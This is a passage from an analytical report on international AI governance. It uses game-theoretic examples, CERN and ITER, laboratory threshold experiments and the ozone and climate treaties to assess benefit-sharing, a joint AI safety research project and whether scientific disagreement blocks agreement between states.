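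Dennis and colleagues suggest the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a possible forum for governments to negotiate a broader exchange. The next meeting will be in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) found that AI governance still lacked systematic mechanisms for spreading the benefits.

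The leading states are distributing AI for their own reasons. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for a partnership that supports AI capacity in developing countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. China has made shared benefits one of the three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. It also promises poorer countries infrastructure and services, and has proposed an international organization for AI cooperation. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the two countries strongly influences how AI's benefits spread.

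Competition between suppliers mostly helps recipients. With two suppliers, a country can look for better terms and is less exposed if one of them breaks a promise. But competition is a problem for a safety regime, because a reward attracts members only if outsiders cannot get it elsewhere. In the example, access was worth 2. If the state can buy access worth 1.5 from a rival supplier without accepting any rules, staying outside brings 4.5 and joining brings only 4. The collaborative would then have to offer access worth more than 2.5 for the state to prefer joining.

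Ordinary commerce also weakens the incentive to join. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and companies also publish capable models that anyone can download. A collaborative that handed out similar systems would give governments no new reason to join. It would have to offer something scarcer, such as large amounts of computing power, early access to the strongest models or help with defending critical infrastructure. The leading states would also have to stop their own companies from selling the same things to outsiders, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the conditions before either could enforce them.

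## Safety research first: a joint safety project

Rival states should find it easier to share a method for making AI systems safer than to share the systems themselves. If American researchers found a reliable way to stop AI models from deceiving their users, China could adopt it, which would make the United States safer. But a state that can use other people's discoveries for free has less reason to pay for its own. Supporters of a joint safety project conclude that governments should pool money for the research, as European countries do for particle physics at CERN.

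Ho and colleagues propose a project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. It would not have to be an intergovernmental organization like CERN, since companies and civil society have much of the expertise.

### Whether companies spend too little

Companies that sell AI systems already do safety research, but they may do too little because many of the harms fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that can create sexual images of real people without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

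A company may also fail to capture the benefits of its research, because competitors can copy a published technique. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this problem is worst for exploratory work, which costs a lot upfront and may help everyone except the company that paid for it. Companies have worked hard to refine established techniques, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from another model's feedback based on written principles.

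The evidence for underfunding is mostly indirect. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), researchers had not studied safety investment in the AI market directly, so the argument relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has since modeled a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. In the model, an agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad legal advice, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and can help it take business from rivals. Competition therefore leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its safety training benefits every agency but its fees recover only part of that benefit.

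This is a small-scale public goods problem. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which would also harm people who never bought from either company. The case for public money is therefore strongest for exploratory research and the most serious dangers, and weakest for ordinary product faults.

### When states need to share the cost

Suppose a research program costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of three states, whoever pays for it.

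| States that split the cost | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Two | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Three | 3.33 | 2.67 | – |

No state will fund the program alone, but all three gain if they split the cost. The agreement is fragile because once two states have promised to pay, the third does better by dropping out and getting 6 without paying. The other two could threaten to cancel the program, but nobody would believe them, since each still gains 1 by carrying on. For this reason, Koremenos and colleagues classify public goods as an enforcement problem.

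A more expensive program can be easier to sustain. If it cost 13 and one of the three states left, the other two would each have to pay 6.5 for something worth 6 to them, so they would stop. Each state would know that its own withdrawal would end the program, so none could ride free. But each could also threaten to leave unless the others gave it better terms.

Now suppose the program again costs 10 but one state values it at 12. That state gains 2 by paying for everything, and the other two get their 6 without any institution. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough money and interest to supply a public good whatever others do. The United States may be in this position, since it has many of the leading developers and could easily afford a large research program.

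Even then, there could be reasons for a joint body. Blomquist and colleagues warn that a great power acting alone may choose measures that mainly serve its own interests, and may make its rivals race harder. Other governments may also distrust safety methods that come from a competitor. Similarly, Ho and colleagues want broad membership in the long run so that developers around the world recognize and use the research. In that case, the project's main benefit would be trust, and who took part would matter more than splitting the cost equally.

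### Discovering a method and getting everyone to use it

The example assumes that the research either happens or does not, but safety also depends on how efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) distinguishes public goods that depend on total effort from those that depend on the best single effort or on the weakest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives asteroid defense as an example of the best single effort, because one successful interception protects everyone. A review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives polio as an example of the weakest effort, since the disease survives if even one country fails to eliminate it. AI safety includes all three kinds. The matches in the last column are judgments.

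| What determines the result | Example outside AI | Part of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | Testing models for many dangers in many languages |
| Best single effort | Stopping an asteroid | Discovering a method that works |
| Weakest effort | Eradicating polio | Applying the method to every dangerous system |

Hirshleifer showed that underfunding tends to be worse than usual when the best effort decides the result, and milder when the weakest does. If only the best effort counts, everyone else's spending is wasted, so each state hopes that another will do the job. If the weakest effort counts, a state that does less also lowers the result for itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found the same pattern in the laboratory, where participants took advantage of one another most when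 the best effort decided the outcome and least when the weakest did.

This supports pooling money for discovery, but not putting it all into one laboratory, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. If five independent approaches each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent. A project that put all its money into one approach would have only a 20 percent chance. A joint project would therefore need to run competing teams or give grants to outside ones.

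Adoption is probably harder than Hirshleifer's theory suggests. His argument works best when everyone has a similar stake in the result. A developer that expects most of the damage to fall on others has little reason to match the other developers' efforts. Full adoption also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each apply a method properly 95 percent of the time, all ten do so only about 60 percent of the time. A research project can make a safety method cheaper and simpler to use, but getting states to require it is a job for a standards and monitoring organization.

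### Who pays, who decides and who gets in

Sharing the cost is a distribution problem. In the example, the three states could each pay 3.33, but shares of 6, 4 and 0 would also cover the program and leave no state worse off than without it. A state can argue for a smaller share by claiming that the research is worth little to it, and the others cannot easily check this. The conjectures suggest wide membership (M3) and perhaps a link to other issues (S2). The states that pay most will want the most control (V2), including a say over which dangers the project studies.

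An enforcement problem would normally favor a small membership (M1). But Koremenos and colleagues cite Robert Pahre's argument that keeping states out is counterproductive when the institution provides a pure public good. Each extra member contributes money without reducing what is available to the others.

Every additional person who can examine a company's best model makes a leak more likely, so Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership and dividing up sensitive information. They also want the project to publish its safety findings. The project could do both if it had separate rules for funding, access and results. Any state could contribute funding, only vetted researchers could work with sensitive models, and everyone could read most of the findings.

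Ho and colleagues also suggest an incentive for members to fund the project. Members could jointly own commercially valuable discoveries or license them cheaply, as CERN does. Outsiders would still get the safety research but not the commercial benefits.

### What CERN and ITER show

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now has 25 members. They pay roughly in proportion to national income but have one vote each, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Slovakia. This contradicts V2. One explanation is that CERN's members have little to fight over. Unlike work on advanced AI, CERN's research must be non-military and published under its founding convention, and it gives no country a quick advantage over another.

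CERN's main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took 14 years from approval in 1994 to its first beams in 2008. A fault then shut it down for more than a year. But CERN has lasted, and its physicists found the Higgs boson, the particle the collider's designers most wanted to find.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a closer political match because its members include rivals: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Choosing the site was a battle of the sexes. France and Japan both wanted the reactor, and talks were deadlocked from late 2003 until June 2005. Japan gave way in return for new research facilities in Japan, the right to nominate the project's first head, and a fifth of the staff positions, although it would pay only about a tenth of the cost.

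When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected to pay about €5 billion and to start the reactor in 2016. Cost estimates now exceed €20 billion, and under the schedule its managers presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034. Some of these problems come from how members contribute. They mostly supply components instead of money, because each government wants its own industry to learn how to make them, and defects in some components have caused long delays.

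A safety project would avoid some of these problems. It could rent computing power immediately and replace hardware as it aged, while CERN and ITER each had to build a unique machine. But members might still insist on spending their contributions at home, on their own chips and laboratories, and ITER's experience is a reason to ask them for cash instead.

Politics affects both organizations. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, which was not a member, in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, while ITER has kept Russia as a full member. An AI project that included both the United States and China would need to keep working despite political conflict between its members, as ITER has, but it might also progress as slowly as ITER.

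### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five separate concepts and found no consistent view of what such a body would be for.

The European Union uses the phrase "CERN for AI" for an industrial plan. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success, and announced a €200 billion investment plan that includes "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centers. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reported that the plan was normally for EU countries, so it could exclude Switzerland, which CERN's founders had chosen as host for its neutrality. The plan would help Europe compete, which is a different problem from the underfunding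 of safety.

The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium is far more ambitious than a joint safety project. It would be the only institution in the world to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban that work everywhere else. Enforcing the ban would require inspectors who could find secret projects, whereas a safety project needs only willing contributors.

A fund would be simpler than any of these. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a meeting in Venice where Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, called for global funds to pay for independent research on AI safety and on ways to verify agreements. A fund needs no site and can support several approaches at once. But it could not provide access to the strongest models, which many safety researchers lack most.

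### What governments already do together

A group of government institutes has started on a much smaller version of joint research. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that they agreed on a new mandate in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

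The members have run three joint tests. The second, described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Total effort counts here because each country can supply speakers and test questions that the others lack. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. According to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), it looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The published participant lists for these two tests name the same nine members and leave out the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

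The network presented its first best-practice guide at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The guide helps independent testers choose benchmarks, compare results and bring out a model's full abilities. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

The network shows that governments will cooperate on how to measure AI systems. This is close to a pure coordination problem, because everyone benefits from comparable tests and gains nothing by using a different one. The network is weaker evidence on whether governments would pool large sums. Its members run their own institutes, and the French one has published advice for testers who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise.

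### Objections to a joint project

Moving safety researchers into a separate institution could make AI less safe, because they may do their best work next to the engineers who build the systems, and companies need safety experts on their own staff. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, which would let people work for the project without leaving their employers. They also hope that the project's prestige and computing power would attract researchers from other fields. The objection would be much weaker if the project mostly recruited new people, but the loss could be serious if it hired a few dozen of the best specialists from companies.

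Companies also have good reasons to withhold their models. A visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn how the company built it. Ho and colleagues reply that much of the research does not need full access. Outsiders can use a model over the internet to develop tests and try to provoke dangerous behavior. They need a model's weights to study how it works internally, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

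This answer works well for research on general methods but less well for dangers that first appear in the newest systems, the dangers that worry most supporters of the project. Governments could require companies to give access to those systems, but in practice the United States would make most of that decision, so it would have great influence over the project even if it paid only an equal share.

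Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures may also make AI more capable, while others may need advanced capabilities to work. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI follow human intentions. It then helped turn language models into popular commercial products. A joint project could concentrate on tests, security and the study of how models work, but it could not be sure that its discoveries would help only safety.

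Some findings are also too dangerous to publish. In a paper for the network, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons. The more a project has to keep secret, the less its research is a public good and the more it is like a club whose members get benefits that outsiders don't.

A joint project may also be unfair, because taxpayers would pay to solve problems that profitable companies create. Blomquist and colleagues caution that shared responsibility must not let leading developers and states escape their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests a way to make companies pay. Governments could require AI companies to insure themselves through a jointly owned insurer, which would in effect make them join a shared safety research venture. Each government could do this separately,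 without an international laboratory, although companies in countries without such a law would still benefit without paying.

AI systems that carry out safety research could make it cheap enough for one state to fund alone. Suppose they halved the cost of the example program to 5, while it was still worth 6 to each state. Any of the three states could then pay for it alone and gain 1, but would gain 6 if another paid. If the states decided separately and at the same time, and behaved alike, game theory predicts that each would pay only about 9 percent of the time, and the program would go unfunded about 76 percent of the time. Agreeing on whose turn it was to pay would solve this, so cheaper research could be funded through a simpler institution.

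Automation would also make the competition for researchers less important, because a project could buy computing power more easily than hire scarce specialists. But the project would depend even more on access to the strongest models, which companies control. The risk of spillover would also grow, because a system that is good at safety research is likely to be good at building more capable AI. People would still have to check the results, and a government may hesitate to rely on a safety method that a rival's AI system discovered and only the rival's scientists have examined. A joint team could check such methods even if it never ran a large laboratory.

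## Whether scientific disagreement is what blocks agreement

People who want to start with a scientific commission think governments have not agreed on rules for advanced AI because they lack a shared understanding of its dangers. If they are right, reaching that understanding would be enough to make agreement possible. Otherwise, governments could all accept the same scientific report and still reject one another's terms.

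### Three kinds of disagreement

"Disagreement about AI risk" can mean three things, and a commission acts directly on only two of them.

Experts may disagree about the risk itself. A commission can reduce this uncertainty about the state of the world by comparing the evidence and pointing researchers to the gaps in it.

Governments may also disagree about what the experts have found, or about whom to believe. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments negotiating the UN panel wanted to protect it from technology companies and from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. A commission helps here if governments trust it more than they trust one another's advisers. But such disputes can continue after scientists agree. Governments in the climate panel already have a fair idea of what the scientists will conclude, yet they have argued over when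 the next reports should appear, partly because an early date would let the findings feed into a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement.

Finally, governments may agree about the risk but disagree about whether a rule is worth adopting. Suppose two states both put the chance of an AI disaster at 10 percent, and a rule that costs each of them 5 would prevent it. State 1 would lose 100 in the disaster, while State 2 would lose only 40. State 1 therefore expects the rule to save it 10 and wants it, but State 2 expects to save only 4 and refuses. A payment of between 1 and 5 from State 1 to State 2 would leave both better off with the rule. More research would not change State 2's decision unless it showed that State 2 had more to lose than it thought.

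Outsiders often cannot tell these situations apart, because a government that dislikes a rule for commercial reasons can always claim that the evidence is weak. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of Europe's restrictions on American beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which could have been meant to protect consumers' health or farmers' profits. In their account, the scientific uncertainty ended when a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled that the hormones posed no health threat. Labels on imported beef would then have let shoppers choose for themselves, but doubts about policing the labels prevented this. Europe kept its ban, and the United States retaliated with tariffs in 1999. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, the ruling should have ended the dispute. However, European officials did not accept that the science was settled, so the case may equally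 show governments disagreeing about whom to believe.

### How knowledge can change the game

Knowledge can change which choice is in a state's interest, as well as correct a mistaken estimate. Suppose two states are deciding whether to hold back from a dangerous line of AI development or race ahead. A state loses 3 by holding back, and each state loses 10 in a catastrophe. The table gives the expected loss for State 1, then State 2, so lower numbers are better.

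| Choices | Any one racer triggers the catastrophe | Each racer adds a 20 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| State 1 holds back, State 2 races | 13, 10 | 5, 2 |
| State 1 races, State 2 holds back | 10, 13 | 2, 5 |
| Both race | 10, 10 | 4, 4 |

In the middle column, a state that expects the other to hold back loses 3 if it does the same and 10 if it races, so it has no reason to cheat, and the two can keep an agreement without inspectors. But this is a coordination game, and talking helps because the states still have to reassure each other. A state that expects its rival to race will race too, losing 10 instead of 13. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the same logic for large emitters such as China and the United States. Each would gain by cutting emissions if it were confident that enough others would do so and that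 together they would avoid the catastrophe.

The right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other state holds back, a state loses 2 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other state races, it loses 4 by racing and 5 by holding back. Both therefore race and lose 4 each, although they would lose only 3 each if both held back.

The result depends on how much risk each racer adds. Racing saves a state 3 and raises its own expected loss by 10 times the risk it adds, so a state will hold back on its own if that risk is above 30 percent. When both race, each also bears the risk the other adds, so both do better by holding back if each adds more than 15 percent. Between 15 and 30 percent, the states need an agreement but each has an incentive to break it. Below 15 percent, both do better by racing, so there is nothing to agree on. If a commission proved that the figure was 20 percent, the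 states would still need an agreement and still have the same incentive to break it.

The 20 percent could instead reflect ignorance of a fixed fact. Suppose the states believe there is a 20 percent chance that one racer is enough to cause the catastrophe, a 20 percent chance that it takes two, and a 60 percent chance that racing is safe. The right-hand column stays the same, so both race and expect to lose 4. Now suppose a commission discovers the truth before either has started. If racing is safe, both race and lose nothing. If one racer is enough, both hold back and lose 3. If it takes two, one can race and lose nothing while the other holds back and loses 3, an average loss of 1.5 each. Weighting these outcomes by their chances, each state loses 0.9 on average.

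Early knowledge is very valuable in this example. But if states learned that it takes two racers to cause harm, better science would replace their uncertainty with a distribution problem, because each would want the other to be the one that holds back.

### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people behave this way by putting 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, up to ten at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Each student also had a separate fund of €20, and lost €15 of it if the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold. Students first proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which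 was binding. They then all chose how many chips to buy at the same time. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, but the students did not know that the game was about climate.

When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. Groups bought about 151 chips on average in the first case and 156 in the second.

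Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Ten groups played this version with a known loss and ten with an unknown one, and they bought fewer than 80 chips on average. Sixteen of the 20 groups bought so few that they were certain to miss the threshold. The other four had at least an 80 percent chance of missing it, and all four did miss when a spinning wheel picked the threshold after the purchases. These students had proposed higher targets than the students who knew the threshold, apparently to encourage one another, but most then contributed less than they had pledged.

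The payoffs explain the change. A student who buys one more expensive chip pays €1 and gets back €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves the buyer an expected €0.15. It also saves each of the other nine students €0.15, so the group gains from the purchase but the buyer loses. If the threshold is known and everyone else pays a fair share, a student who drops out triggers the disaster and loses the full €15.

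The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds cover a range of w chips, one more chip saves the buyer €15/w, which exceeds €0.95 only when w is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges above and below that value, with ten groups for each range.

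| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18 percent |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. In the 140 to 160 version, no group escaped it. The results for the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper, so the second experiment probably extends the first rather than independently repeating it.

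This result is a problem for a commission. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a major advance in most sciences, but in the laboratory it did not save any of the players. Advances in knowledge may do little for cooperation until they reach a certain point, and then do a lot.

In practice, people also learn more after they have begun to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a longer game with 240 people in groups of six at the University of Western Australia. Each person had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the groups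 that didn't know the threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or $108–$132.

Among groups that knew the threshold, 90 percent paid in $120 or more, compared with 30 percent of groups that never received a warning, 40 percent of those given the wide warning and 70 percent of those given the narrow one. With ten groups in each version, even the gap between 30 and 70 percent could be chance, although the narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Late knowledge helped, but not reliably, since only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, which would have cost each member $22. Hurlstone and colleagues add that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, so a vague warning is better than none.

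### From chips to AI

The finding that an uncertain loss did no harm does not show that a commission could concentrate on what would trigger a catastrophe and leave the size of the damage open, because even the smallest possible loss in that experiment was €10. With a threshold of 150 and the other nine students buying 15 chips each, a student does better by dropping out only if the expected loss is below €5.25. A student who believed there was less than a 35 percent chance that the €15 loss was real would therefore have a reason to leave. Many disputes among AI experts are about whether a catastrophe could happen at all, and the experiments did not test that kind of doubt.

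They also left out much of what makes AI difficult. The students were identical, none of them could gain a lasting advantage by letting the group fail, and everyone accepted that a threshold existed. AI has no agreed equivalent of 150 chips, because researchers do not know which abilities or what scale of training would make a system uncontrollable, or whether a single threshold separates safe systems from dangerous ones. If there is no threshold, the danger would grow gradually, as in the right-hand column of the game above, and more research would not turn the problem into a coordination game.

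Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators can design treaties to make cooperation self-enforcing without first finding the threshold. A treaty can restrict trade with countries that stay out, so that each state wants to join if the others do. It can also set technical standards that become more useful as more states adopt them, which is how the shipping treaty MARPOL limited the oil that tankers release into the sea. If these methods work for AI, governments do not have to wait for experts to agree on where the danger begins.

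### When ignorance helps

The theory of rational design more directly challenges the idea that scientific disagreement blocks agreement. According to Koremenos and colleagues, uncertainty about behavior usually makes cooperation harder, but uncertainty about the state of the world "may, under certain conditions, make cooperation easier". They do not specify the conditions. One well-known possibility is that states will accept fair rules while none of them knows who will lose, a situation the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called a veil of uncertainty.

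Suppose an AI accident will strike one of two states and cost it 10, and a rule that costs each state 3 would prevent it. If each state thinks it has an even chance of being the victim, each expects to lose 5 without the rule, so both accept the rule. If a commission then announces that the victim will be State 1, State 2 has no reason to pay 3 and will accept the rule only if State 1 gives it at least that much. State 1 would be willing to pay up to 7, so a deal is still possible, but the two states now have to bargain over how much State 1 pays.

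Koremenos and colleagues also warn that uncertainty can have the opposite effect and make a distribution problem harder to solve. One possible solution is a temporary agreement, which states in a model by Koremenos plan to renegotiate once experience has shown who benefits most. Such agreements become more attractive as uncertainty about the division of gains increases, but less attractive when other changes make it hard to see the agreement's own effects. So much else is changing at once in AI that governments might learn little from a trial period.

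Governments are uncertain about the harms of AI but know fairly well who would bear the burden of limiting it, which is close to the worst combination for an agreement. For example, nobody knows which country would suffer most if someone used an AI system to create a pandemic, but a limit on training the largest models would clearly fall first on the few states whose companies train them. A commission would help most by studying what triggers the danger. Country-by-country estimates of gains and losses could make the bargaining harder, although poorer countries have good reason to ask for them.

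### Ozone and climate

The dates do not fit the contrast that supporters of a commission often draw between the ozone layer, as a case where science led to a treaty, and climate change, as a case where politics got in the way.

| | Ozone layer | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with general aims | 1985 | 1992 |
| First treaty with binding cuts | 1987 | 1997 |
| Scientists attribute observed changes to human activity | 1988 | 1995, in cautious terms |
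| Result | Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals | Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent above their 1990 level |

Governments have signed at least two environmental treaties before scientists fully agreed on the problem. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but its cause was still in dispute in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. An international panel attributed the hole to CFCs the following March. Governments also signed the 1992 climate treaty before scientists could confidently attribute the observed warming to people.

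The ozone case does support a more modest claim for science, since knowledge seems to have strengthened an agreement that states had already reached for other reasons. In 1987, governments had a plausible mechanism for ozone loss and a recent joint assessment of the atmosphere by scientists from several countries. After the 1988 findings, they agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely, initially by 2000, and later moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. The parties and the treaty stayed much the same, but the rules became stricter as the evidence improved.

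But alternatives to CFCs became cheaper during the same years. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. It was well placed to sell the replacements, for which the treaty had helped to create a market. Cuts had looked affordable even earlier. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American officials later estimated that deep cuts would save the country far more than they cost, even if it acted alone. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered nearly everything, and their substitutes were expensive for decades. A state that cut its emissions bore the cost itself, while most of the benefit went to other states.

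The number of producers also differed, since a small group of chemical companies made most CFCs while every economy burns fuel. Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty, which Barrett and Dannenberg credit with protecting the ozone layer, were also easier to apply to a few chemicals than to everything that uses energy. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can isolate the effect of the science.

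Climate negotiators have tried to use a threshold as the students did. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 presented a limit of 2 degrees Celsius of warming as the scientific view. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted the number to come from scientists because a limit chosen by politicians would not have been credible. But scientists had not found that disaster begins at 2 degrees, and within a year governments were discussing 1.5. A widely cited estimate of the carbon dioxide concentration at which the polar ice sheets would collapse ranged from 350 to 550 parts per million. Countries then pledged less than their own target required, as students did when they did not know the threshold. Scientists agreed that warming is real and that people cause it, but they could not tell negotiators where the threshold was, which is the knowledge that changes the game in the laboratory.

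AI shares features with both the ozone and climate cases. Few companies train the most advanced models, as few companies made CFCs, but AI has uses throughout the economy, as fossil fuels do. The largest open question is how much restraint would cost. A safety method that cost developers little would play the role that replacement chemicals played in protecting the ozone layer, and governments might adopt it while experts still disagreed about the danger.

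### What the evidence on AI shows so far

AI experts disagree widely about the technology's most severe risks. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on the question's wording, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 or 10 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of them put it at 10 percent or more. Only about 15 percent of the researchers who received the survey answered it, so the figures may not represent the field. The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, found experts similarly divided over whether people could lose control of AI systems. Some thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

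A spread like this matters for policy, because governments that consulted different researchers could reasonably come down on opposite sides of the same rule.

Experts can still write a common document. The experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had full discretion over its content, although governments had nominated most of its advisers. Such a report helps somewhat with the second kind of disagreement, over what the experts have found. It does less for the first, because a report can describe a dispute accurately without settling it.

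The commission's findings risk coming too late, as the UN panel acknowledged when it described the evidence dilemma. UN News (2026) connected the dilemma to the pace of AI, which today's systems of governance were not designed to match. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about climate tipping points, whose warning signs can be false alarms, can fail to appear, and tend to come late, when few options remain. In the two-racer example, a discovery was worth 3.1 to each state because it came before either had started racing. It would be worth nothing if it came after both had raced.

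The dilemma is a reason to spend more on research now, while knowledge can still change the outcome, but also a reason not to delay agreement until the research is finished. A government can fund a commission while it negotiates simple precautions.

It is too early to credit the UN panel's July report with changing any government's position. Its co-chairs described it as a common baseline that governments everywhere could use, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and delegations had it when they met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua's account of the launch quotes both co-chairs and Secretary-General António Guterres, who urged leaders to act "without delay", but it quotes no government. Any change of policy since then would also be hard to attribute to the report, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the same summer, and a government that became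 more worried may have been reacting to that incident.

The clearest evidence about a leading state comes from February, when the United States voted against the panel's members before the panel had made any findings. Its delegate objected to the UN's authority and did not dispute the science. Better evidence about AI would not answer that objection, although it might make a similar body outside the UN more acceptable to Washington.

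### What would settle the question

Governments could provide the best test of whether scientific disagreement is blocking agreement. Before the panel's next annual report, due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, each government could say which finding would lead it to accept a particular rule, such as mandatory testing of whether AI models help with biological weapons, and which would lead it to drop the idea. If governments named findings that research could plausibly deliver, and then acted on them, that would show that missing knowledge had been blocking agreement. If a government could name no finding that would change its position, something else is holding it back. A government might make such a promise insincerely, but breaking it in public would at least be embarrassing.

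Even without such promises, analysts could compare issues within AI, using the panel's labels for how well the evidence supports each claim. If scientific disagreement is the main problem, they would expect governments to agree sooner on dangers with strong evidence than on those with weak evidence, when the rules are about equally burdensome. If the burden of the rules and rivalry matter more, they would expect governments to agree first on the least burdensome rules, however uncertain the science. The comparison would have to cover the states that host the leading developers, because other states give up little by agreeing.

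A change in governments' estimates of the danger would also be informative. If officials in Washington and Beijing both came to rate the danger as highly as the most worried scientists do, but still refused limits because neither trusted the other to keep them, the obstacle would be the rivalry between the two states rather than scientific disagreement. If they instead began to trade drafts of an agreement within months, the commission's supporters would have been right about the order in which to proceed.

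## What kind of game the leading AI states are in

Even if the United States and China agreed on how dangerous advanced AI is, they might still not restrain it. That would depend on how each ranked the possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, or one races while the other waits. These rankings also determine which of the four proposed bodies could help. Inspectors are useful when both states want restraint but fear that the other will cheat, but not when both would rather race. AI companies' preferences also matter, because the companies build the systems and lobby over the rules.

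### Four readings of the rivalry

Holding back could mean that a state stops its companies from building more powerful systems until they can show that the previous ones are safe. Racing means letting them build as fast as they can. The table ranks the outcomes for one state.

| Reading | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | It races alone | Both hold back | Both race | It holds back alone |
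| Assurance game | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
| Deadlock | It races alone | Both race | Both hold back | It holds back alone |
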